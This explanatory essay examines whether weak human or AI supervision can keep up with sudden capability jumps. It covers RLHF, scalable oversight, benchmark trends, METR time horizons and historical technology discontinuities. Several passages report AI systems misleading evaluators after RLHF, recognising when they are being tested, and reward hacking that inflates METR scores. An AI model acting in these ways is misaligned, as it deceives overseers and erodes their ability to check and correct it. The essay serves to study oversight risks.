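# Sudden jumps in AI capability and whether oversight based on weak supervision can keep pace

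## Weak supervision and why a capability jump could defeat it

AI developers train and check their systems using supervisors, which are people or models that label, judge or monitor another model's work. A supervisor might be a contractor ranking two answers, an engineer reviewing a program, or a second AI system reading the first one's logs. Supervision is weak when the supervisor is less capable at the task than the model, as in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025). The capability gap is the difference in ability between the two on a stated measure. Oversight means understanding a system's behavior well enough to correct or stop it, and being able to do so. Weak supervision can still provide some oversight, but a sharp rise in capability from one model to the next could widen the gap until supervision stops working without anyone noticing.

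Code review is the most familiar example. Suppose a model that programs better than the engineer checking its work submits a two-thousand-line change, with a note on what the change does and why. The engineer reads the note, skims the code, sees that the tests pass and approves. This doesn't establish that the code is right, because the same model may have written the tests, and its note influences how the engineer reads the code. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), which covers an analysis from the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI, describes how reviewers drift towards the agent's own account of its intentions. Over months, the agent's blind spots also become part of the tests and documents that later reviewers treat as the standard.

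Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They also measured human review in 2,135 open-source repositories. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate where the researchers could trace AI use, and to 46% where they could not. Yet people still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes without traceable AI use, the same share as before. This evidence is only suggestive, because cleaner code could also explain the drop in comments and open-source projects are not frontier labs. Evidence from inside the labs is mostly anecdotal, such as OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam's remark, quoted in the paper, that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

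### How a supervisor's judgement gets into a model

A model can become more capable than its supervisor because most of its ability comes from pre-training, the first stage of training, rather than from the supervisor. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that in this stage developers feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples and adjust its internal connection strengths, or weights, when it makes mistakes. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and nobody has to grade its predictions because the text already contains the right answer.

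The resulting model encodes a lot of knowledge but follows instructions poorly. Developers then fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In the simplest version, people supply the outputs they want, called labels, and the model learns to produce similar ones.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) goes further and trains the model on people's preferences. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 with a team of 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on a set of about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked competing outputs for prompts from a second set of 33,000, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that predicts which output a contractor would prefer. Finally,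 the researchers trained the language model on a third set of 31,000 prompts, without human labels, to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Contractors preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The procedure optimises a prediction of approval. If a contractor cannot tell a subtly broken program from a sound one, the rankings contain that mistake, the reward model learns it, and the last step trains the language model to exploit it. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group of people. In mathematics and some programming, developers can avoid part of the problem by rewarding answers that a machine can verify, but a great deal of work cannot be checked this way.

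Training labels are only the first place where the supervisor's judgement matters. Before release, developers test the model, and somebody has to decide what to ask and what counts as a pass. A good average score can hide poor reliability, meaning that the system doesn't consistently do what it should across repeated runs and changed conditions. Once the model is in use, people or other models monitor it, partly by reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts. Human attention is already scarce at this stage. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has a reasoning model review about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, roughly half an hour later, while people at Anthropic review about thirty summaries a week.

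Labels, tests and monitoring can all miss the same errors, so they should not be counted as three independent safeguards. If labellers cannot see an error, testers of similar skill will not think to test for it, and a monitor built on the labellers' judgements will probably let it through.

### From a shortage of time to a shortage of ability

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "scalable oversight" for the task of making good use of limited oversight. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The designers would like to reward the robot according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. That would take too long for every training example, so they rely on easily measured signals such as visible dirt on the floor, and the robot may learn to hide the mess. This problem is milder than the one discussed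 here, because the user is able to judge the office and lacks only the time.

Six years later, the emphasis had moved to ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Researchers now also use the term for methods that raise a supervisor's effective ability, such as debate between models, written critiques and splitting a task into parts.

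OpenAI started a research programme on this problem in July 2023. Its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, argued that RLHF depends on people's ability to supervise, that people will not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, and that current techniques therefore will not scale to superintelligence. The company promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then and set a four-year deadline. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and have it do much of the remaining work. That December, the team's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) described humans as the "weak supervisors" of the future and gave the example of a model that writes millions of lines of code that even experts would struggle to understand.

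Human reviewers' time is still scarce. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists the cost of frequent human evaluation as a problem alongside the complexity of what people have to evaluate. Bodkin and colleagues think that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human reviewers long before the output exceeds what an expert can understand. Even a good engineer is in practice a weak supervisor when they have forty changes to approve in one morning.

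### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting trouble from a capability jump runs as follows.

1. Developers validate their oversight methods on models that already exist.
2. Each method tolerates only a limited capability gap between supervisor and model.
3. A better method takes time to build and test.
4. Capability can rise past the tolerance before the better method is ready.
5. The supervisor may see no sign that this has happened.

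If all five premises hold, a developer can lose oversight of a new model that has passed every check. The premises are worded with "can" and "may", so the argument establishes only that this is possible. Its likelihood depends on quantities nobody has determined precisely, especially the sizes of the tolerance and the next step.

Developers can validate oversight methods only on existing models, and behaviour changes when the model does. When a lab swaps in a new coding model, Help Net Security reports, the monitor keeps applying rules based on the old model's behaviour until someone updates them. Researchers can partly work around this by pairing a strong existing model with a deliberately weak supervisor and keeping the correct labels only for scoring. This imitates the future capability gap between models and their supervisors. But the experiment may make the method look better than it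 is, because future models may copy human errors more easily than today's strong models copy the errors of weaker ones, as OpenAI pointed out.

Two kinds of experiment test how large a capability gap weak supervision can tolerate. In one, researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's labels and check whether it outperforms the weaker model, a result called weak-to-strong generalization. In the other, they give the supervisor help and test how well it copes as the gap widens. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises 2024 experiments in which weak language models judged stronger ones. The judging worked in some conditions but broke down when the gap became too large. Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with an unreliable model did substantially better than either the model or the people alone. So weak supervision can tolerate some gap, and helping the supervisor can probably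 increase the gap it tolerates.

The record so far gives little reason to expect a better method soon. A decade after the cleaning robot example, Bodkin and colleagues could find no documented case of a frontier lab using a scalable-oversight protocol in production, though some labs may be using one without publishing it. OpenAI's four-year programme ended early, and Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes the team as having collapsed. In *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, Singh quotes a September 2026 statement by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. The best hope of a shorter wait is that AI systems will take over much of the safety research, but researchers would then also need to know whether those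 systems are reliable.

The most disputed step is whether capability can grow faster than the replacement can keep up. The evidence comes from the history of other technologies, trends in AI performance, and the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains within a year or two. He co-authored the 2016 paper and co-invented RLHF, so his view deserves weight, though it remains a forecast. Developers can also choose to train a model only slightly more capable than the last, provided they can measure the difference and are willing to let a rival go first.

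Failures of weak supervision are most dangerous when the supervisor can't see them, and there is direct evidence that this can happen. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), evaluators approved a model's answers more often after RLHF, even though the answers were no more correct. The experimenters could tell because they had the correct answers, but someone supervising a superhuman system would have only the approvals. Tests before release have a related weakness. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and its good behaviour is then weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. According to Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, testers found that OpenAI's model Astra recognised tests about half the time.

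### Jumps, accelerations and steady progress

A capability jump is a rise well above what the earlier trend predicted for that date. People often use "jump" for any fast progress, but a jump differs in practice from an acceleration, which is a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Identifying either one requires a trend on some measure, such as a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Progress can also be steady but too fast for the people supervising it to keep up.

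Some arithmetic shows how each of these can defeat an overseer. Let *m* be the margin, the gap that a method tolerates minus the gap today. If models improve at rate *c* and supervisors, with their tools, at a slower rate *s*, the margin lasts

*m* / (*c* − *s*).

Suppose that, on a hypothetical capability index, the margin is 12 points, models gain 10 points a year and supervisors gain 4. Models pull ahead by 6 points a year, so the margin lasts two years. A team that needs eighteen months to build a better method finishes six months early, while a team that needs three years fails even without a sudden jump. If models start gaining 16 points a year, the margin lasts only one year and the faster team finishes six months late. A jump of 15 points uses up the whole margin on the day the new model arrives, so even a very fast team will be too late unless it started beforehand.

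The cases differ in how much notice the overseer gets. Steady progress gives the most, if anyone is watching the margin. Even then, supervisors encounter capability gains one model at a time. If a developer skips a release, the next model may be exactly on trend and still be twice the usual step up from the last one.

Capability is only half of the account, since a modest model with control over important systems may need more supervision than a brilliant one that answers trivia. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, offer a broader quantity for the case of AI research itself:

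oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved.

They distinguish both terms from oversight capacity, which covers expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. A company can have ample capacity and still skip the review because it is slow or expensive, so adding capacity does not by itself close the gap.

Automating AI research can both narrow and widen the gap between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved. It can free researchers to spend more time on review, and it produces far more complete logs than a person would keep. AI tools may also catch errors more cheaply than people do. But automated researchers generate more code and make more decisions per hour, companies may employ fewer people able to check them, and those who remain may lose their detailed knowledge of the system. Chan and colleagues add that faster progress could raise the stakes of individual decisions,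 since developing the next model might bring a much larger capability jump than it does today. A jump can therefore increase the oversight needed while making existing methods less effective.

The most direct measure of the gap among the fourteen proposed metrics is a retrospective count of defects in AI-generated research work, grouped by how much oversight each piece received. Because the count is retrospective, it comes late, and it can include only the defects that somebody eventually found.

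## Measuring whether a jump has happened

Measuring a capability jump starts with deciding what the earlier trend was. AI Impacts, a research group, developed a four-step method for this while studying older technologies such as ships, bridges and telegraph cables. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump by how many years sooner a result arrived than it would have at the old pace.

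1. Choose a metric and collect its record values with their dates.
2. Fit a trend to the earlier records and work out its yearly rate.
3. Predict today's value from the last record and that rate, and subtract the prediction from the actual value.
4. Divide the difference by the earlier yearly rate.

Suppose the record was 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. On that trend, it would be 610 today. If a new machine reaches 800, it is 190 units above the trend, which is a jump of 95 years at 2 units a year.

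The prediction includes the growth expected in the years since the last record, so catching up after a stall does not count as a jump. AI Impacts (2019) also considers the quality of the earlier data, since a new point off the line is not very surprising if the earlier points are sparse or scattered. The choice of curve can matter even more than the data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was roughly 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which steepens faster.

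AI Impacts ignored jumps equal to less than ten years of progress at the previous rate. That cut-off is too high for modern AI, where the trends themselves are only a few years old. A much smaller jump should concern overseers if it uses up the time they were counting on to build the next oversight method.

### The calculation on a general index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that the highest score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Its earlier estimate was 15.

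OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The record on April 23 was 162 and Astra scored 167, a rise of 5 points in 133 days. At 14 to 15 points a year, the expected rise is 5.1 to 5.5 points. Astra's score was on or slightly below the trend, so there was no jump on this measure.

Epoch's index is too imprecise to rule out a small jump. Its 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, which set the April record, runs from 159.0 to 164.9, a range equal to five months of progress. Epoch also revises old scores as data come in. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166, but by November Epoch had revised the score to 169. Subtracting the April record of 162 from the November figure would show a seven-week jump created entirely by the revision. Measuring from a very recent record causes a similar error. Claude Fable 5.1 came out two days before Astra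 and scored 164 in Lee's comparison, so Astra gained 2 points in two days, which again looks like a seven-week jump. Using a longer baseline and taking all scores from the same edition of the index avoids both errors.

The same calculation does find a probable jump two years earlier. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. It scored 136.6, and the previous record, set 84 days before, was 130. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year, so the trend predicted 131.4, and o1-mini was about ten and a half months early. The 90% interval runs from three months to a little over a year. The estimate also relies partly on hindsight, because Epoch fitted the slope to data that included some models released after o1-mini. The records from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 rose by 3 points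 a year, and at that rate o1-mini was two years early.

When o1-mini was released, nobody could have known whether it was a one-off jump or the start of faster progress, because that depends on the models that follow. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) revisited the question with more data. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four metrics, repeatedly hiding the later results to test how well each curve predicted them. On three metrics, two separate straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast, so there was both a jump and an acceleration. The fourth metric, WeirdML V2, showed neither. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and labs have not focused their training on conditions like these.

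Given this finding, Astra shows no jump only because the trend it is measured against got steeper. If the record had risen from 130 in June 2024 at only the 6 points a year of non-reasoning models, it would have been about 143 in September 2026, and Astra would count as four years early. The absence of a jump therefore should not reassure an overseer whose methods improve at the old pace.

Epoch AI points out that all three metrics that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a machine can check the answer. Progress may have been slower on work that is hard to check, which is where weak supervision is most likely to fail and where there is the least evidence.

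### Why one test can leap while the index climbs steadily

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up in September, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). The top score rose more than a hundredfold in under six months, even though Astra was exactly on trend.

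Both results can be true because a test score is not proportional to ability. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each benchmark, relating a model's index value to its expected score. At the bottom of the curve, nearly every question is too hard, so a better model scores almost no higher. In the middle, a similar improvement lets a model answer many more questions, so the score rises quickly. Near the top, the model already answers most questions correctly, so its score can rise only a little.

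On a hypothetical benchmark, a model with an index value of 165 scores 50%, and each additional point multiplies the odds of success by about 1.65. A model at 155 therefore scores 0.7%, one at 160 scores 8%, and one at 170 scores 92%. At the recent rate, a 5-point gain takes a little over four months. Someone watching only the benchmark would see almost no progress for four months, then a rise from 8% to 92% within the next nine.

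This shows only that steady progress could have produced the ARC-AGI-3 scores. Astra may also have improved unusually fast at this kind of puzzle, and a general index would average out such a gain. ARC-AGI-3 alone cannot show whether it did, because the benchmark has no results from before March and so no earlier trend for comparison.

Averaging across subjects is a serious drawback for anyone supervising a particular kind of work. Lee also calculated separate indices by subject. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. The frontier therefore advanced in September for teams checking proofs but not for those reviewing code.

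A model can have a high index value and still be unable to do a whole job. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a model that formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested that model and five others on tasks from Epoch's work. None of the six met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index.

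### Emergent abilities

Researchers argued over whether sudden gains are real long before ARC-AGI-3. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did well. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. In one of their examples, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on sums with a few digits until they reached 13 billion weights, when their scores rose sharply. If abilities really arrive like this, testing today's model reveals little about what the next one will be able to do.

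In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that apparent jumps in ability often come from how a test is scored. A test that demands an exact match gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit, so a model that goes from three wrong digits to one appears not to have improved. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, the sharp rise became smooth. With a larger set of test questions, even the small models did better than chance. In a large public collection of tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. By choosing a harsh enough metric, the researchers also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly.

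Later work supports the criticism, but not in every case. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On some tests, including school mathematics problems, performance stayed at chance until prediction error fell below a certain level, even with metrics that give partial credit. Also in 2024, Schaeffer and other colleagues examined why test scores had remained so difficult to forecast. They found that scores on multiple-choice tests depend on how much probability the model gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one, and that the probabilities of the wrong options are hard to predict.

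So a smooth metric often exists, but researchers usually find it after the event. An overseer needs it beforehand.

### When the threshold is real

A ten-step task in which every step must succeed illustrates the scoring argument. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Success per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% |
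| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

A modest improvement in each step makes the model more than five times as likely to finish. Schaeffer's side would correctly say that the underlying skill improved gradually and that the all-or-nothing score exaggerated the improvement.

For an overseer, though, the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. A break-in that fails at the ninth step takes no data, and a program that is nine-tenths finished may be useless to its user. If harm or usefulness depends on completing every step, the move from 11% to 60% is a real change rather than an artefact of the metric, even if the underlying skill grew smoothly.

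Success on the whole task shows how much danger or value there is now. Success per step gives testers earlier warning because it changes while the whole-task score is still near its minimum, but they miss that warning if they record only passes and failures.

A model that can retry reaches the threshold at a lower success rate per attempt. If it succeeds on 11% of attempts and can try twenty times without anyone stopping it, it has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. The same model would look mostly incapable on a single-attempt test.

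The same arithmetic applies to the supervisor. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of serious errors. If a project contains ten of them, the reviewer catches them all 60% of the time. If the model produces five times as much work of the same quality, the project contains fifty, and the chance of catching them all falls to 8%, even though the reviewer still catches 95% of serious errors.

### What the test set-up adds

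To take a test, a language model needs a harness, which is software that passes it the questions, carries out its actions and manages its memory. When ARC Prize ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9% with a harness that had memory-management features OpenAI designed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the higher figure.

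Comparing the 99.9% score with other models' scores on the standard harness would credit the model with 37 percentage points that came from software engineering. The standard harness is therefore the right choice for measuring a trend. Safety decisions should not rely on it, because users will run the model with the best software they can find, and an overseer has to be ready for the system that scores 99.9%.

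Test-makers also change the questions. The company Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index, another average over many benchmarks, twice in the week after Astra came out. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's report *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* shows Astra's score falling from 61 to 55 to 53, and Fable 5.1's from 66 to 57 to 53. Neither model had changed, but Artificial Analysis had dropped a saturated test, on which the best models scored too near the maximum to be told apart, and had added harder ones. It had also raised the share of hidden questions from 20% to 45%, so that models could not do well by memorising answers.

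The revisions changed the gaps between models as well as their scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra 6 points ahead of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the final version. A company blog, noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, notes that the two had been practically level on the version in use at launch. The saturated test may have hidden a real gain, or the new tests may happen to suit Astra. Either way, whether OpenAI's step looks substantial or nonexistent depends on the version used. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave GPT-6.2 Astra a 5-point lead over GPT-6 Astra. It also rated a smaller model, with 57 points, level with GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 53 in September, so the scale had evidently shifted again.

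Familiar questions can also inflate a score. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. According to noze, the score drops to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, which a model may have read about in training.

### Too few long tasks, and cheating

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, produces the best-known measurements of the time horizon. It first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to do it. It then runs the model on every task several times and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also reports an 80% horizon.

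Long tasks are expensive to make and to time. The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. As a result, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was wide, running from under 3 hours to over 12 around a central estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes. The ends of that interval are about two doublings apart, or six months of progress at the 89-day doubling time METR found for the period since 2024. A smaller jump would be indistinguishable from measurement error.

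Replacing the older suite of 170 tasks also moved the trend. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. GPT-5's horizon went from 16 times as long as the GPT-4 version's to 59 times as long, a difference of almost two doublings, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

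The tasks are also tidier than most work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they are self-contained and that a program can score them. When METR instead graded agents' work as a whole, the agents performed substantially worse. A jump on these tasks need not mean an equal jump on work that a person has to judge.

Cheating can change a result more than any of this. A model may satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which people then review. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR published three values for the 50% horizon, depending on how it treated the cheating runs: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The lowest value counts those runs as failures, and the highest counts them as successes. If horizons double about every four months,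 the lowest and highest values are a year and a half of progress apart. METR did not consider the figures robust.

The lowest value is the fairest estimate of what the model can do without cheating, but it would be odd for an overseer to ignore the other values. A model that cheats often enough to multiply its score by 24 has shown a capability that matters a great deal to anyone checking its work.

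### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave only selected organisations access because of its hacking ability. Many people saw the model as a break from the trend.

METR's results cannot show whether Mythos was a sudden jump in capability. METR put the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. When it added the result to its public tracker on May 8, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos, had a horizon of about 12 hours. If horizons double every four months, a model exactly on trend would have reached about 17 hours when Mythos was released. That is already above the reliable range, so METR would have reported the same result for an on-trend model as for a far more capable one.

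The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, used a more informative measure. It ran Mythos on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6, which is a large but not startling improvement. It also finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. The ten-step arithmetic would suggest a jump like this in finished attacks. Nobody was defending the simulated network against the intrusion, so the result doesn't show that Mythos could take over a well-protected company. In May the institute also found that recent models were ahead of the earlier trend on its cyber tasks more generally.

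Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, called the announcement overblown. That is defensible for general capability, since METR's measurement fits steady progress as well as a jump. It is much less convincing for hacking. A security team that had relied on models getting stuck halfway through an attack lost that protection with this release, whether or not the underlying skill had grown smoothly.

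### Mathematics in 2026

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems. The best scores on it look like a jump when plotted on one chart. The record was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025 and later reached 48%, and Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

These scores aren't directly comparable, because the first two come from the original set of 50 problems and Astra's comes from a corrected version. Epoch published that version, with 43 Tier 4 problems, in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. Errors can lower scores, since a model that solves a problem correctly still fails if the answer key is wrong. GPT-5.5 came out in April and cannot have beaten the record of 48% on the old problems, yet it scored about 75% on the corrected ones, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by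 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. A good part of the apparent leap from 48% to 97.6% therefore comes from the change in problems.

The corrected set has three comparable scores: 75% for GPT-5.5 in April, 88% for Claude Fable 5 in June and 97.6% for Astra in September. Percentages compress differences near the top, so a fairer comparison uses the log-odds, the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures. Log-odds rise in a straight line if ability grows steadily along a logistic curve. The three scores become 1.1, 2.0 and 3.7, which is a rise of 6.9 a year from April to June and 7.3 a year from June to September. Astra therefore continued a trend that was already very fast.

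A trend based on three points is fragile, and the last point is especially uncertain because a score of 97.6% corresponds to 42 problems out of 43. If Astra had missed one more problem, the second rate would have been about 4.4 instead of 7.3, and progress in mathematics would appear to have slowed. The evidence favours rapid, fairly steady progress over a sudden break in the summer of 2026, and it is consistent with Epoch's earlier finding that progress in mathematics accelerated when reasoning models arrived.

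FrontierMath Tier 4 can't measure how much the next model improves on Astra, which left one problem unsolved in that run. A slightly better successor and a vastly better one could both score 100%. Supervising a model's mathematics therefore requires a harder test, with scores for existing models, before the next model arrives.

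## Forecasting a jump from past technologies and scaling trends

Overseers who rely on measuring a new model can detect a jump only after it has happened. Earlier warning has to come from forecasting, and a reasonable starting point is how often other technologies have departed from their trends.

In *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), AI Impacts applied its years-ahead calculation to 37 technological trends. It found ten "large, robust discontinuities", events that clearly departed from the trend and each brought more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Five more events brought clear jumps of ten to a hundred years. Another 48 also came at least ten years early by this calculation, but the earlier records were too sparse or erratic for this to mean much.

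The first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the past trend in explosive power for a given weight. Over roughly a thousand years, chemical explosives had improved from half the power of the same weight of TNT to twice its power, while the bombs of 1945 had about 4,500 times its power. A technology can also make a huge jump on one metric and no progress on a closely related one. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was 2,085 years ahead of the trend for short messages, which had previously taken over a week by ship. But the cable needed 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

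The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how a jump can build up unseen. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years, but none could fly far enough to compete with ships. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, which would have put it only six years of progress ahead of the liners if it had had the range. By the time aeroplanes could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so, they were fast enough to raise the record speed for a crossing about fourfold, equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump over aeroplanes in 1957. Grace thinks someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted that jump, because a ballistic missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all.

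Several of the large jumps depended on a threshold in something other than the quantity being measured, such as range for aircraft or critical mass for bombs. Others happened because someone pursued a metric that few people had cared about. Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern* far larger than any earlier ship, and it never filled its holds. The German army's Paris Gun sacrificed accuracy and payload to shell a city from 75 miles away, and sent its shells 25 times higher than any earlier projectile. Trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. A lab that focused its training on a neglected skill might produce a similar jump in that skill without any new science.

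Jumps also tended to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change of this kind, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. In 1987 a new superconductor worked at a temperature 140 years ahead of the trend, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace warns that this pattern was a quick observation and needs checking, but the release of o1-mini in 2024 fits it. An overseer who sees a jump should probably plan for faster progress afterwards.

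Only two of the trends concerned AI. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a result four years ahead of the trend stood out. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that many people regard as the start of modern AI, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Two cases are too few to show that AI improves more smoothly than other technologies.

### Correcting for the choice of cases

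AI Impacts found at least one large, robust discontinuity in 32% of the trends it studied. This is too high an estimate for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. They started with inventions that had a reputation for abrupt progress and offered a bounty for further suggestions. AI Impacts treats these rates as a loose upper bound.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to remove this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list compiled without regard to jumps. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big and assumed that a thorough investigation would confirm a third of those as large and robust. That leaves 4 of the 50 technologies, or 8%, which he rounded to 10%.

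To turn this into a yearly rate, Sempere looked at how long the big discontinuities took to arrive. Leaving out printing, the average wait was 88 years, counted from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. This suggests a chance of about 1% a year for a technology that has a discontinuity at some point, and 0.1% a year for one picked at random. For AI, he raised the chance of a discontinuity at some point to 30% and the yearly chance if there is one to 2%, which multiply to 0.6% a year. He admits he had no principled method for this adjustment.

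The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that a third would survive scrutiny. This has some support, since AI Impacts had studied eight of the same technologies and confirmed three. But AI Impacts had chosen those eight because they looked promising, so the true share could well be lower. Sempere also judged most of his cases from a Wikipedia article. The evidence therefore supports an estimate little more precise than "somewhere around one in ten".

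A bigger obstacle to using these rates for AI is that a "large" discontinuity is far bigger than the jumps that matter to an overseer. If a model's time horizon doubles every four months, a jump equal to a century of progress would be 300 doublings. The closest thing to a relevant base rate comes from the Epoch index, which shows at least one probable jump, the arrival of reasoning models, between March 2023 and September 2026. One case in three and a half years is weak evidence, but it suggests a much higher risk than 0.6% a year.

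### Do weaker versions come first?

Forecasting AI progress from base rates means treating AI as one more technology. Researchers have argued for years over whether general intelligence is a special case, usually when discussing "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from having modest effects to transforming the world.

Christiano made the best-known case for continuity in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that a worse version of something is usually easier to build than a good one, so before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will build a slightly less capable one that is already enormously useful. Investors have strong reason to fund it. If a developer can raise a sum to train a system that could take over the world, it would have been worth spending half that sum six months earlier on a system that merely transformed the economy. Christiano regarded nuclear weapons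 as the biggest exception to this pattern.

He proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Even that would be fast by current standards, since doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year and the world economy now grows at about 3%.

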